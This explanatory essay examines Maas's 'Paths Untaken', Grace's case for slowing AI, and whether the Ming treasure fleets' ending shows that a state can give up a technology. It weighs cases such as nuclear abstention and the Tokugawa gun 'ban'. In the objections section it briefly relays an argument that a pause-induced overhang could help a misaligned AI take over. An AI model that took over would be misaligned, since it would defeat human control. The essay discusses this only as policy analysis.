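# Matthijs Maas's "Paths Untaken" and the Ming treasure fleets as a precedent for restraint in AI

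## What "Paths Untaken" surveys, and where the Ming fleets appear

*Paths Untaken* is a short essay about technologies that governments, firms or inventors delayed, abandoned or never built. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, published it on 9 August 2022 on Verfassungsblog, an academic forum for legal scholars, as part of a debate on "Longtermism and the Law". Longtermism is the view that the distant future, and the people who may live in it, should weigh heavily in present decisions. Some people who hold this view fear that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe, but doubt that anyone could hold back its development. Maas tests that doubt against history. He finds a surprising number of forgone technologies and takes them as grounds for somewhat less pessimism about AI.

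"Paths Untaken" does not discuss the Ming treasure fleets, an older episode that often comes up in the same conversation. Between 1405 and 1433, Ming China sent seven large state fleets into the Indian Ocean under the admiral Zheng He, and after 1433 it sent no more. The dynasty also had a "sea ban", the *haijin*, which prohibited private overseas travel and trade and was first issued in 1371, before the first voyage. In the popular telling, a leading state gave up a capability without being forced to by a rival, which would make the fleets a natural entry in a survey like Maas's.

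### Joy's question and the vocabulary of restraint

Maas asks whether people could actually delay or give up certain powerful technologies if protecting the long-term future required it. He takes the question from the computer scientist Bill Joy, who published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in 2000. Joy worried about several emerging technologies, including AI, and did not believe that people could build adequate shields against them. Looking back at arms control for nuclear and biological weapons, he concluded that the only realistic course was relinquishment, "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous". Maas thinks Joy's picture of the particular dangers was early and in some ways outdated.

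That is a question about feasibility, so a person can answer yes and still think slowing AI would be a mistake. Maas allows for that position.

Maas's central term is restraint, which he defines as "a decision to withhold indefinitely from the development, or at least deployment" of a technology. The definition requires a decision, so a society that never thought of a device has not shown restraint about it. It also covers a state that develops a technology and then declines to use it. Delay is a looser idea, because a technology is delayed if it arrives years or centuries later than it could have, whether or not anybody chose this. Relinquishment, in Joy's sense, means giving up the development or use of a technology, and the word best fits technologies that somebody already has.

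Maas also distinguishes unilateral restraint, which one state or organisation adopts without an agreement with others, from coordinated restraint, which several parties agree on or converge on together. Sceptics expect no state or company to hold back alone, because AI would give its holders such strong advantages. They also expect no general ban, because governments would struggle to negotiate, monitor and enforce one for a fast-moving technology with both civilian and military uses. The treasure fleets are mainly relevant to the argument about unilateral restraint, since nobody suggests that the Ming court stopped the voyages under a treaty.

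### Six causes of delay and a list of abandonments

The historical part of the essay is brief, little more than two dense paragraphs and a caveat. Maas first lists remarkable delays, some of them centuries long, and attributes them to six causes:

- People overlooked an easy improvement. Weavers had been at work for some five thousand years before the flying shuttle, a device that speeds the thread across the loom, appeared in 1733.
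- Inventors and investors were unsure what the law allowed. In England they left mechanised sawmills alone for centuries because of a widespread and mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed them.
- Local taste ran the other way. Electric cars held an equal share of the US market in the 1900s, then lost ground as buyers came to see cars with combustion engines as more masculine and better suited to touring.
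- A government imposed a policy from above. Maas's example is a 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled Japan until 1868.
- Politicians or officials fought among themselves. Infighting held up India's nuclear weapons programme and the Soviet Union's early force of intercontinental missiles.
- Earlier choices had already drawn money and attention elsewhere. Neural networks, the approach behind today's leading AI systems, may have lost decades because hardware and funding favoured symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. Maas uses the computer scientist Sara Hooker's phrase for this, a "hardware lottery".

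Few of these examples meet Maas's own definition of restraint. No one decided to withhold the flying shuttle, and the American drivers who preferred petrol were only choosing which car to buy. The sawmill investors did hold back, but because of a supposed law that did not exist. Only the Tokugawa ban plainly involves an authority deciding that its subjects should go without a technology. Maas partly acknowledges this by calling the whole collection "candidate cases" and saying that the delays *seemingly* had these causes. Still, several of the delays were accidents, so they are not evidence that societies can choose to hold back.

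His second list comes closer to the definition, because it covers technologies that somebody considered and then either did not pursue or dropped. It has ten numbered items, several of which include more than one case. The broadest concerns nuclear weapons. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 programmes to build them, and abandoned most. The physicist Edward Teller planned weapons with a yield of ten gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, but they were never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, or "death dust", which would have spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. They did so without a formal agreement, as an attempt to ban such weapons by treaty had failed.

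Two of the abandonments involve computing. A Soviet committee ended OGAS, a plan for a national computer network that Maas describes as an early "internet". In the early 1990s DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, cancelled its ten-year Strategic Computing Initiative, which had aimed to build "machines that think". It moved the money to more applied work, such as modelling nuclear explosions. DARPA's cancellation is the only case on the second list in which a government gave up on building AI itself, and Maas does not suggest that fear of the machines played a part.

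Motives vary across the survey, and Maas concedes they are often hard to establish. Sometimes the people in charge thought, rightly or wrongly, that a technology would not work, would cost too much or would duplicate something they already had. In other cases he points to political instability, quarrels between institutions or diplomatic haggling. He finds genuine concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure in only "a few cases." Those few matter most to anyone hoping governments will give up a dangerous form of AI *because* it is dangerous. The rest support a weaker claim, that a technology may go unbuilt even when it is feasible and strategically promising. How far either claim applies to AI depends on an argument about hidden cases and competitive pressure that Maas makes separately from the list.

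### The longlist

The essay draws on a much larger, unfinished online table that Maas calls his longlist. In comments on an internet forum, he said it held about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment after development, many of which still needed "much further analysis and investigation". He said the project covered unilateral, coordinated and externally imposed restraint. The essay's pairing of unilateral and coordinated restraint leaves out the third kind, which matters for any precedent because a state that stops under compulsion from a stronger power gives no evidence of whether it would have stopped willingly.

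Maas also assessed how strong the restraint was in the candidate cases and how well they transfer to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work. He labelled the assessment subjective. The 160 cases are therefore leads for research. They don't give a success rate, because nobody has compared their number with the number of tempting technologies that people did build.

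When he wrote one of these comments, Maas expected to turn the material into a paper or post within about a month. The table was still incomplete in June 2023, when the philosopher John Danaher interviewed him for the podcast episode *Can we pause AI Development?* Danaher linked to the table as an "incomplete longlist database of candidate case studies" and introduced the cases as "apparently successful" slowdowns.

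### Which texts name the Ming fleets

*Paths Untaken* does not mention the treasure fleets, Zheng He or the *haijin*. Its nearest case is the Tokugawa firearms ban, which it lists under top-down government policy. The two cases are alike in that the government of a large East Asian state turned away, for a very long time, from a technology its people had already mastered. But Maas gives the Japanese ban half a line, as an example of one cause of delay. He does not say why the shogunate imposed it or how thoroughly it worked, and he draws no general lesson from it about states that act alone.

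The fleets are also missing from the best-known essay to draw on his survey. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argued that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down without giving it much thought. She supported the point with her own list of valuable technologies whose progress or uptake looked drastically slower than it could have been. In a note, she credited Maas's spreadsheet, *Paths Untaken* and the language model GPT-3 with some of the inspiration.

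Her criterion was narrower than his, since she wanted cases where concern about safety or ethics slowed progress. All her examples are modern. The first is medical research: the US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also lists nuclear energy, fracking, human cloning, geoengineering, and the moratorium that early recombinant DNA researchers organised among themselves. To add the treasure fleets to her list, one would have to show that the Ming court stopped the voyages out of similar concerns.

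AI Impacts kept a related catalogue, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, last updated in October 2023. The group uses the label "resisted technological temptations" only for cases where people passed up a technology because of harms that would not soon fall on the decision-makers, such as risks to distant people. It had investigated geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It also listed about a dozen further possibilities, from airships to chlorofluorocarbons, but not the Ming voyages.

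The Ming treasure fleets do appear in a later work by Maas, *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI published in November 2023. It gathers historical cases that researchers might use to think about AI policy, including a group on why states have started large technological programmes. Under "Technologies pursued for prestige reasons", it lists the Ming treasure fleets, the US-Soviet space race, and the French nuclear weapons programme. The neighbouring entries cover wartime development, strategic megaprojects, and the risk that a state starts a race because it believes, perhaps wrongly, that a rival is pursuing the same technology.

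Maas cites a single work for the fleets, a 2018 article in *International Organization* by the political scientists Paul Musgrave and Daniel Nexon. Its title, "Defending Hierarchy from the Moon to the Indian Ocean", pairs the Ming voyages with the race to the Moon, and Maas also cites the article for the space race. Its subtitle includes the phrases "symbolic capital" and "political dominance". Maas thus took the example from scholarship on how leading powers use spectacular projects to support their standing.

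Three pages later, Maas gives delay and restraint their own entry, in a group about how technologies spread or fail to spread. He mentions weapon systems, nuclear power, geoengineering and genetically modified crops, attributes the outcomes to regulation, public opposition and historical contingency, and refers the reader to *Paths Untaken* and the work of AI Impacts. He does not list the fleets there. His prestige entry doesn't rule out that ending the voyages was also an act of restraint, since a state can start a programme for glory and later decide to give it up, but he makes no claim in that entry about how or why they ended. Anyone who cites him for the Ming case as a precedent for relinquishment is adding their own inference.

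### Maas's own position, and his later work

In 2022 Maas thought restraint deserved exploration alongside the alternatives. He did not hold that it was warranted, or that working towards it compared well with other work on AI governance, so it would be a mistake to cite him as having advocated a halt to AI then. In *Paths Untaken* he notes that longtermists have generally wanted humanity to develop advanced AI eventually, because safe systems could bring great wealth and scientific progress and help against other global catastrophes. He thinks the case for permanently giving up some forms of AI becomes strong if one believes that safe alignment (making such systems act in line with human values) is "astronomically unlikely". Otherwise he treats restraint as a backup strategy, and in the last paragraph he allows that it may not be desirable at all.

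Maas held to this position after public interest in a pause had grown. The abstract of *Pausing AI* (2023), his online talk for Chalmers University of Technology that April, repeats the historical argument but adds that it does not show restraint to be desirable at present, or easy, or wise. He wrote that the argument supports treating the study of restraint as a legitimate part of steering technology.

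Since then his published work has moved mostly to other subjects. In his November 2023 review, he cited the short essay from 2022 as a reference on restraint. He is now a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, and the recent publications on its page about him include a research article on "treaty-following AI" from December 2025 and the proceedings of a workshop on "law-following AI" from May 2026. None of the titles from 2025 and 2026 refers to restraint. The closest in theme may be his book *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, which Oxford University Press published in September 2025. Its abstract describes the course of AI as "not preordained" and its governance as a human choice, an idea also present in the 2022 essay. In the book, though, that choice depends on effective global institutions, whereas a single court decided to keep the Ming fleets at home.

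## The argument from forgone technologies to slowing AI

Many people assume that somebody will build any feasible and valuable technology, whatever one government or company decides. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated a careful version of this assumption, the "technological completion conjecture". It holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The conjecture sets no date, so it is consistent with a delay of fifty years, which would matter a great deal to someone who wants time to make AI safe. Maas and Grace argue against a cruder belief, that trying to slow a technology is futile.

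### Maas's argument from missing cases

Maas begins with the known cases of technologies that were delayed or abandoned, some of which people at the time thought inevitable. If military and economic incentives always prevailed, there would be few such cases.

He then argues in his Verfassungsblog essay that there are more cases of restraint than we know of. People remember frightening new weapons and failed arms treaties, while a weapon that nobody built tends to end up in the "obscure footnotes". Some decisions left no public documents, and some technologies are so absent from modern life that nobody now suspects they were ever a serious option. People who rely on memory will therefore underestimate how often restraint happens.

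Even in known cases where a state gave up a promising project because of its risks, its cost or moral doubts, later observers often assume that the project could never have worked, and that the state would have raced ahead if it had seen a chance. Maas thinks this assumption is often wrong. It also makes the belief in inevitability very hard to disprove, because believers can count every technology that was built as confirmation and dismiss the rest as infeasible.

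Maas concludes from these premises that forecasters who allow for the missing cases should be somewhat less pessimistic about restraint for AI. He compares the missing cases to an "anthropic shadow", the idea that history understates the risk of extinction because no one survives an extinction to record it. Both gaps in the evidence bias estimates in a predictable direction. His argument uses the outside view, which means judging a case by how similar cases turned out, and he wants forecasters to use it alongside their detailed view of AI. He considers the record of restraint imperfect, but better than one would predict from rational self-interest and often better than people at the time expected.

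Maas warns against high optimism about restraint, says that history offers no blueprint, and notes that AI lacks several features that helped in the past. He does not conclude that restraint is likely or put a number on how far a pessimist should revise their view. He also draws a more practical conclusion that, since states gave up technologies for many different reasons, there may be many ways to influence such decisions, such as changing how policymakers think about AI, altering the interests of rival agencies, or steering investment towards different hardware. That conclusion could hold even if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

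### Grace's list, and coordination without treaties

Grace set a narrower test, requiring that caution or ethics slowed the technology, and many of Maas's cases would fail it. Her cases are therefore better evidence that worry about a technology can hold it back.

In another respect, Grace's rule is looser than Maas's definition of restraint, because a technology qualifies if its progress or uptake is drastically slower than it could be. Her list includes nuclear energy and fracking, although both are widely used. It also includes the covid vaccines, because people died while the trials went through all the usual steps. Cases like these support slowing AI down much better than they support never building it. Grace also includes nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons, but adds that maybe these "just aren't useful".

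She offers separate evidence that economic pressure is weaker than people think. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. No one was trying to hold penicillin back during those eleven years, and the incentive to develop it was enormous, since bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930.

Grace's most distinctive claim is that people coordinate on a huge scale without anything like the worldwide treaty sceptics tend to imagine, which every party has a reason to break. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost nobody would gain from it. Few people wear Victorian clothes in the street, though many find them handsome, because it would now seem strange. If advanced AI is likely to kill the people who build it, then building it resembles eating sand, and spreading good information might be most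 of what is needed to prevent it. If fewer people are convinced, stigma could still discourage researchers, and countries with similar interests could pass similar laws without negotiating them.

Human cloning and the genetic modification of people are her closest real examples. As far as she knows, countries barely pursue either, even though it might make them more competitive and they never explicitly agreed not to. Someone in China did use the gene-editing tool CRISPR on babies and went to prison for it, which shows that the norm has force but that one determined person can break it. The world can cope with a few edited children, but many people who fear advanced AI think a single project could cause a catastrophe.

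The comparison with sand also depends on what governments believe. In the formal model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), a moratorium serves a state's own interest once the harm from losing control of AI is large enough relative to the other quantities in the model. Governments act on the harm they perceive, so the paper looks for signs that they perceive more of it. It cites the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, and polling in which about 60% of people supported the call. It concludes that the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than most people assume. This is encouraging for Grace's view, though a poll about a six-month pause is only indirect evidence of how a government would weigh a lasting one.

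### Objections to slowing down

One forum reader slightly opposed slowing AI but agreed with the individual arguments in Grace's essay and thought the forum should feature it. The reader also relayed two objections from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, both of which would matter even if history proved that slowing a technology is easy.

Shah's first objection is that a pause can create an "overhang" of unused potential. If developers stop training more powerful systems while chips and algorithms keep improving, whoever resumes can advance very quickly. Shah thought this would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over. Grace had considered some related arguments, including that fast progress now might make later progress smoother and safer, and judged that they could go either way. One of her proposals, limiting the supply of computing hardware, would also reduce the hardware part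 of an overhang.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a more current version of the problem, in which two leading powers pause AI development under inspection while their computing power keeps growing. Neither gains on the other, but each year a country that secretly broke the agreement would have more computing power. It could surpass the paused systems sooner, leaving the other country less time to respond. The paper still finds that a mutual pause benefits both sides as long as each has time to respond to a secret advance, so the benefit depends heavily on the pause's length and terms.

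Grace's historical cases are little help here, because delay did not usually make the technologies more dangerous. The strep A vaccine, for example, did not become more dangerous during the decades when the US government barred human trials. If AI does have an overhang, the fact that other technologies were easy to slow does not show what would happen when an AI slowdown ended.

Shah's second objection was that a slowdown would fall hardest on the most careful developers. Public pressure might lead to limits on companies that employ safety teams and say they are building artificial general intelligence, while others escape by saying they only make powerful tools. In reply to a similar worry, Grace points out that the people who could slow AI include many outside the AI safety community and outside the United States. She adds that countries with quite different cultures have often become similarly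 cautious about risky technologies. Her answer makes broad rules seem more achievable, but it doesn't show that lawmakers would write them well enough to cover the companies Shah thought might escape.

Another reader disputed Grace's claim that persuading people is fairly easy. Grace had found taxi drivers and a make-up artist receptive, but this reader's friends and family thought the idea was crazy. Both anecdotes are much weaker evidence than a survey.

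### A list is not a rate

The outside view requires the rate at which people give up tempting technologies, which we can't calculate from Maas's longlist without knowing how many such technologies they faced. Suppose all 160 or so candidates on the list are genuine. People then gave up half of the tempting technologies they faced if there were 320, but 1% if there were 16,000.

Maas is right that undiscovered cases would raise the rate, since each one adds to both the top and the bottom of the fraction. If there were another 160, the rate of 50% would become 67%, and the rate of 1% would become 2%. The unknown number of temptations therefore affects the rate far more than the missing cases do.

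Nuclear weapons are a useful exception, because there is a natural way to list the states that could have tried. In his 2023 review, Maas reports that 74 states decided to build or use nuclear reactors, and that observers at some time thought 69 of them potentially able to pursue weapons. If the groups he gives do not overlap, they divide up as follows:

| What the state did | Number of states | Share of the 69 |
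|---|---|---|
| Acquired nuclear weapons | 10 | 14% |
| Ran a weapons programme and abandoned it | 7 | 10% |
| Made a considered decision not to try | 14–23 | 20–33% |
| None of the above on record | 29–38 | 42–55% |

On these figures, 59 of the 69 states, or 86%, never got the bomb. That overstates restraint in Maas's sense, which requires a decision, because many of the 59 may never have seriously considered getting it. A fairer count includes only the 31 to 40 states that clearly faced the choice. Of these, 21 to 30 held back (68% to 75%), which is still an impressive share for a weapon of such strategic value. The 2022 essay's claim about abandoned nuclear programmes included some that states had only considered. In the later count, only seven states ran a programme and then gave it up. Most of the others that held back decided not to start one.

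Even so, this is a rate for individual states, and the world as a whole did get nuclear weapons. If each of the 69 states had an independent 86% chance of abstaining, the chance that all of them would abstain would be about one in 50,000. Real states influence one another, so the calculation is only an illustration, but it shows how a technology can be almost certain to appear even when most states forgo it. The nuclear record is encouraging if the danger of AI grows with the number of countries that have it, but much less so if the first system is dangerous enough by itself.

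Maas credits the nuclear restraint of 59 states to a mixture of norms, treaties, export controls, domestic politics and American efforts to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Some of those states were under heavy pressure, so their abstention is weak evidence that a state would hold back on its own.

### Electric cars and Tokugawa guns

Two of the examples in Maas's count are open to question. A reader on an internet forum found it deeply implausible that electric cars declined because petrol cars seemed more masculine. The reader proposed weak batteries as a simpler cause, noting that the energy density of batteries rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. If batteries were the problem, the electric car was an inferior product that had to wait for better technology, and its decline isn't evidence of restraint.

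Someone replied that culture and technology are too entangled to separate. Electric cars seemed feminine partly for technical reasons, since they made shorter journeys and needed no hand crank. They also polluted far less, and if buyers had cared more about that, investors might have put more money into improving them. The first reader was not persuaded and asked for a way to measure the supposed effect of masculinity on sales.

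Economic historians have since tested a third explanation, the slow spread of electricity grids. Taalbi and Nielsen (2021), in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, used data on more than 36,000 American passenger car models to estimate why manufacturers chose one kind of engine over another, and found that the grids' slow spread had a key effect. In their simulations, grids that arrived 15 or 20 years earlier would have tipped the balance towards electric cars, especially in big cities. Bakker (2021), in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, estimates that 68–79% of cars could have been electric if the grid had come twenty years sooner.

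Taalbi and Nielsen also gave a less technical account in the Scientific American article *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*. Early electric cars cost more than petrol cars, but not relative to their performance. By the 1910s they averaged about 90 miles on a charge, but the industry had already largely committed itself to petrol. These findings count against the simple explanation that batteries held electric cars back. They also leave only a small role for Maas's cultural explanation, since Taalbi and Nielsen expect that petrol cars would still have done better for touring and in the countryside. The case fits better under another of Maas's headings, where earlier choices and investments close off a path. It is an example of a technology that could have spread much sooner, but no one chose to hold it back.

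The Tokugawa firearms ban, which looked like a stronger case, never happened, according to Enomoto's *Giving Up the Gun* (2018). Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, popularized the story in English with a 1979 book arguing that the Japanese stopped using guns for over two centuries after 1637. Japanese historians reject this claim and have plenty of evidence against it. In 1687, peasants in the Matsumoto domain, a territory governed by a lord under the shogunate, owned more than 1,000 guns, while the warrior class had 200. The 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 hunting guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. After a major uprising in 1637–8, a lord confiscated 324 firearms from the surviving rebels in his domain, and his successor gave them back the following year.

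The authorities did regulate weapons, but mainly to distinguish warriors from everyone else and to curb private violence. Villages kept track of guns and could refuse one to a man they thought unsuitable. Lords and peasants also seem to have had an informal understanding not to fire on each other, even during protests. This was a kind of restraint in how guns were used, and in some ways it is more interesting than the legendary ban.

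Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, adds evidence that the shogunate did hold back gun production. It put a major gunmaking centre under a magistrate, required approval for orders, and paid gunsmiths a stipend to keep them from seeking unauthorised customers. In Sakai, another centre, output fell from 3,883 guns in 1653 to about 500 or fewer by the end of the century. The Japanese knew of flintlocks from 1643 but never widely adopted them. Still, perhaps 150,000 to 200,000 guns remained in circulation. Maas's example therefore shows only a long slowdown in making and improving guns. It happened under a regime that wanted to stay in power and faced no serious war at home or abroad, whereas rival AI developers are in nearly the opposite position.

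People may forget many cases of restraint, as Maas says, but they can also hold on to a false one because they like its moral. In the Japanese case, Enomoto suggests that Perrin's story appealed to readers in the 1970s who dreamed of a world without nuclear weapons.

### What historical analogies can establish

Even an accurate historical case may not apply to AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works on the lessons of nuclear history for AI. Critics often object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, whereas AI is software with uses across the whole economy. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close resemblance. People can draw on nuclear history for concepts to discuss rivalry between states and for warnings from policies that failed. It also makes ambitious proposals for AI, such as international control,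 harder to dismiss as unthinkable. Between 1944 and 1951, leading figures seriously discussed handing control of atomic energy to an international body, though the plans failed.

Maas's survey is most convincing as a refutation of the claim that states *never* give up a promising technology. One well-documented case is enough to refute that claim, without any estimate of how often states give up such technologies. A forecast about AI requires much more, and Hatz collects several reasons for caution. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that no one can rerun history to check what caused a decision. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied early attempts at international control of nuclear weapons, warn about relying on a single case and about biases in the historical record. AI is also changing so fast that the most relevant analogy may change before researchers finish studying the previous one.

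Detailed studies can be less encouraging than a list. In 2015 Grace herself examined the physicist Leo Szilard's efforts to keep research on nuclear fission secret before anyone had built a bomb, and found that they had limited or ambiguous success at best. In another work that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues compare two attempts at nuclear control. The Soviet Union rejected the American Baruch Plan of 1946, which it saw as a way to preserve American dominance. They argue that the later Non-Proliferation Treaty did better because by then each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share an idea of what stability would mean and what they would gain from collective restraint.

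## Why the Ming voyages ended, and whether that counts as restraint

Neither Maas nor Grace argues from the Ming voyages to AI, so anyone who wants to use them as a precedent has to supply the argument. A reasonable reconstruction is:

1. Ming China had a valuable capability in its ocean-going fleets.
2. It gave up that capability by choice.
3. Nobody forced it to.
4. The decision lasted.

Therefore, a leading power can give up a powerful technology unilaterally. The first three premises are about the voyages and the people who ended them, while the fourth depends on what happened over the following centuries.

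### The fleets and their size

Most of the seven fleets sailed under Zheng He, a eunuch who served the Yongle emperor. The early fleets went to Southeast Asia, Sri Lanka and India, and later ones reached the Persian Gulf, Arabia and East Africa. *Fir and Empire*, a history of timber and forestry in China, puts each fleet at around 250 ships. Musgrave and Nexon write in *Defending Hierarchy from the Moon to the Indian Ocean* that the first voyage carried seven ambassadors, ten deputy ambassadors, 800 sailors, and 26,000 soldiers and officers.

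Historians disagree about how big the largest vessels, the "treasure ships", were. Zheng He's official biography gives their length as 44 *zhang*, which some scholars convert to between 385 and 440 feet (117 to 134 metres). At that length they would be the largest wooden ships ever built, more than four times as long as Columbus's flagship. But the figures come from weak sources, including a fantasy novel and histories written centuries later, and inscriptions from the 1430s suggest that the ships were smaller and fewer. The doubts go back at least to Wake's *The Myth of Zheng He's Great Treasure Ships* (2004). Blussé (2017), in *Oceanus Resartus; or, Is Chinese Maritime History Coming of Age?*, thinks that even Joseph Needham, the great historian of Chinese science, was too ready to believe in gigantic ships. Sixth Tone's *The Forgotten Legacy of China's Greatest Explorer* gives a more modest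 estimate of up to 70 metres.

The lower figure would fit an existing trend, since the biggest Chinese ships had already reached about 200 feet (61 metres) under Kublai Khan in the thirteenth century. His fleets had as many as 4,000 vessels.

### How the voyages stopped

The court stopped and restarted the voyages several times. In the spring of 1421, lightning set fire to three halls of the new imperial palace in Beijing. The Yongle emperor thought this might be a warning from Heaven and asked his officials for criticism. *The Cessation of Zheng He's Voyages and the Beginning of Private Sailings* (Siu 2023) reconstructs what followed, mainly from the Ming Veritable Records, the dynasty's official chronicles. The officials concentrated on the voyages, probably because attacking the emperor's policies as a whole would have been too dangerous. The emperor suspended the voyages and the building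 of new seagoing ships, but he also imprisoned leading critics. A sixth fleet still sailed in 1421–22, taking foreign envoys home.

Early in 1424 the emperor ordered another voyage, but he died that summer. His son, the Hongxi emperor, had relied on the officials' support to win the throne, and he promised in his first decree to end the voyages. He died within a year, and the next ruler, the Xuande emperor, revived the voyages in 1430. Xia Yuanji, the long-serving finance minister and one of their firmest opponents, had just died. The seventh fleet left in 1431 and returned in 1433.

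When the Xuande emperor died in 1435, his heir, the Zhengtong emperor, was eight years old, and senior officials took control of the government. They cancelled all plans for further voyages, abolished the post of commandant of seagoing vessels, and disbanded the troops attached to it. They ordered seagoing ships demolished or converted into "fast boats" that could not sail in deep water. They transferred marines to river transport and cancelled most official production and buying of silk, porcelain and ironware. By the middle of the century, according to *Fir and Empire*, the navy had shrunk to half its former strength or less.

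The last fleet came home in 1433, which is usually given as the end date, but the decision that finally ended the programme came two years later.

### Burned ships, lost records and the death penalty

Popular accounts make the ending more dramatic. Everhem's *Zheng He*, on a general-interest website, says "the ships were burned". Everhem's *Zheng He Treasure Fleet*, on the same site, says the fleet rotted in the docks instead. It adds that the government burned the records and eventually made it a capital offence to build a ship with more than two masts.

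The evidence Siu cites for the ships, from 1435–36, concerns demolition and conversion, with no mention of fire, and covers only Zhejiang province. Siu takes it as a sign of a wider effort to dismantle the navy. That is plausible given the other measures, but the evidence does not show that the court destroyed the whole fleet.

When the Chenghua emperor, who reigned from 1465 to 1487, asked about the voyages, high officials supposedly had the records destroyed to dissuade him from sending new fleets. Siu's source for this story is a book on foreign lands by Yan Congjian, who wrote about a century later. Even if the story is true, the destruction happened more than thirty years after the last voyage. Teaching texts such as Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *The China That Europeans Discovered* still repeat that officials systematically destroyed the documents, but a good deal survived, including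 three accounts by men who took part and the texts in Oregon State University's *Inscriptions of Zheng He, 1431*.

Writers who date the death penalty for building large ships usually put it around 1500, more than sixty years after the last fleet returned. The penalty was part of the restrictions on private seafaring, which were a separate policy from the voyages. An order from 1433, recorded in a chronicle entry that Wade translates in *Southeast Asia in the Ming Shi-lu*, renewed an earlier coastal prohibition and promised informers half of an offender's family property. It was issued under the Xuande emperor, whose own fleet had just come back from the Indian Ocean. He evidently saw no contradiction between sending out state fleets and restricting private voyages.

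### Four explanations

Cost, which historians have most often blamed for the end of the voyages, explains why officials wanted cuts in general but not why they worked so hard to eliminate this one programme. The Yongle emperor was certainly spending too much. Besides sending out the fleets, he built a new capital, rebuilt the Grand Canal, led five campaigns against the Mongols and annexed Annam, in what is now northern Vietnam. His government printed money to pay its debts, and by the end of his reign the economy was close to collapse. But the voyages took only a relatively small part of the budget. *Fir and Empire* cites the historian Edward Dreyer's view that the treasury could bear their cost, and adds that the Yangzi shipyards had filled orders for hundreds or even thousands of ships a year in earlier centuries.

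A better explanation, from Siu, is that the voyages let the emperor bypass his officials' control of public money. The palace and the government shared a set of treasuries, and the Yongle emperor issued special edicts letting his eunuch commanders take money and goods from these treasuries for the fleets. The goods they brought back went into stores that eunuchs controlled, and officials needed the emperor's permission to use them. The government therefore paid for the voyages while the emperor kept the proceeds. He and his successors could have funded other projects the same way.

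The officials' actions in 1435 and 1436 fit this account well. In their first month in control, they audited the palace. They then took over the treasuries from the eunuchs and gave the boy emperor a fixed income, funded by converting 15% of the empire's tax grain to silver. They also used an order in his name to obtain three million catties (roughly 1,800 tonnes) of pepper and sappanwood from a eunuch in Nanjing.

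Siu also argues that the voyages made money, and calculates that the court made a gross profit of 700–1,900% or more on reselling pepper. That figure doesn't settle whether the voyages were profitable overall, because it leaves out the cost of building the ships and feeding 26,000 soldiers. The argument about control doesn't depend on this figure, or on a deep hatred between officials and eunuchs. Zheng He was on friendly terms with many high officials, and the worst hostility between the two groups came later.

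A third explanation is the military threat on the northern frontier. In 1449 the Mongols defeated a Ming army and captured the Zhengtong emperor. The historian Lo Jung-pang, in a posthumously published study of the early Ming navy, argued that this defeat led the Ming to shift military resources from the sea to the land. In the *Editor's Preface* to that book, Elleman also cites the loss of Annam in 1427 and the falling value of Ming paper money. The dates count against all three as causes of the final halt. The Mongol victory came 14 years after the officials had begun dismantling the programme. Annam was lost before the seventh voyage, which sailed anyway, and paper money stopped losing value under the emperor who ordered that voyage. The frontier better explains why no one restarted the voyages after 1449.

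The last explanation is that new emperors had different needs. The Yongle emperor had overthrown his nephew in a civil war, and Musgrave and Nexon argue that he sent out the fleets to prove his right to rule. His successors inherited the throne legitimately, so they had less need to prove theirs. This explains the cancellation in 1424 better than the revival in 1430. Musgrave and Nexon suggest that the seventh fleet may have sailed only to take foreigners home. Yet it went as far as Hormuz, on the Persian Gulf, and came back with envoys from about ten states, much like the earlier voyages. Siu's account explains the revival better, since the emperor at the time was forceful and his most powerful opponent had just died.

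These findings support the third premise. No foreign power made China stop, and no navy in the Indian Ocean could have. The second premise is weaker, because China's policy changed with whoever held power. Two emperors wanted the voyages and restarted them after a halt, and the officials who finally ended them were ruling on behalf of a child.

### The comparison with Project Apollo

Musgrave and Nexon focus more on why anyone paid for the voyages than on why they ended. They ask why leading powers invest in enormously expensive projects that they do not expect to bring much military or economic benefit. They answer that rulers whose right to lead is in doubt sometimes seek legitimacy by spending on "symbolic capital", meaning goods or performances that win recognition from the audiences they need to convince.

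The most useful recognition for the Yongle emperor came from foreign rulers who acknowledged him as their superior. The fleets brought as many as 48 states into the Ming tributary system. They also brought back giraffes, which the court declared to be *qilin*, mythical creatures said to appear in the reign of an illustrious ruler. President Kennedy sought symbolic capital through a spectacular "first" in space, after the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and put the first person into orbit.

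The two cases differ in almost every other way, which is partly why Musgrave and Nexon chose them. If the same mechanism explains both, it is less likely to be peculiar to one society. They use process tracing, which means working out what evidence each rival explanation predicts and checking which predictions hold. If the Ming court had wanted profit, for example, it should have kept the fleets cheap, and it would be a strange coincidence for the trade to become unprofitable just as one emperor died. If it had wanted security, it should have spent the money on its wars in Vietnam and Mongolia, where the fleets were useless.

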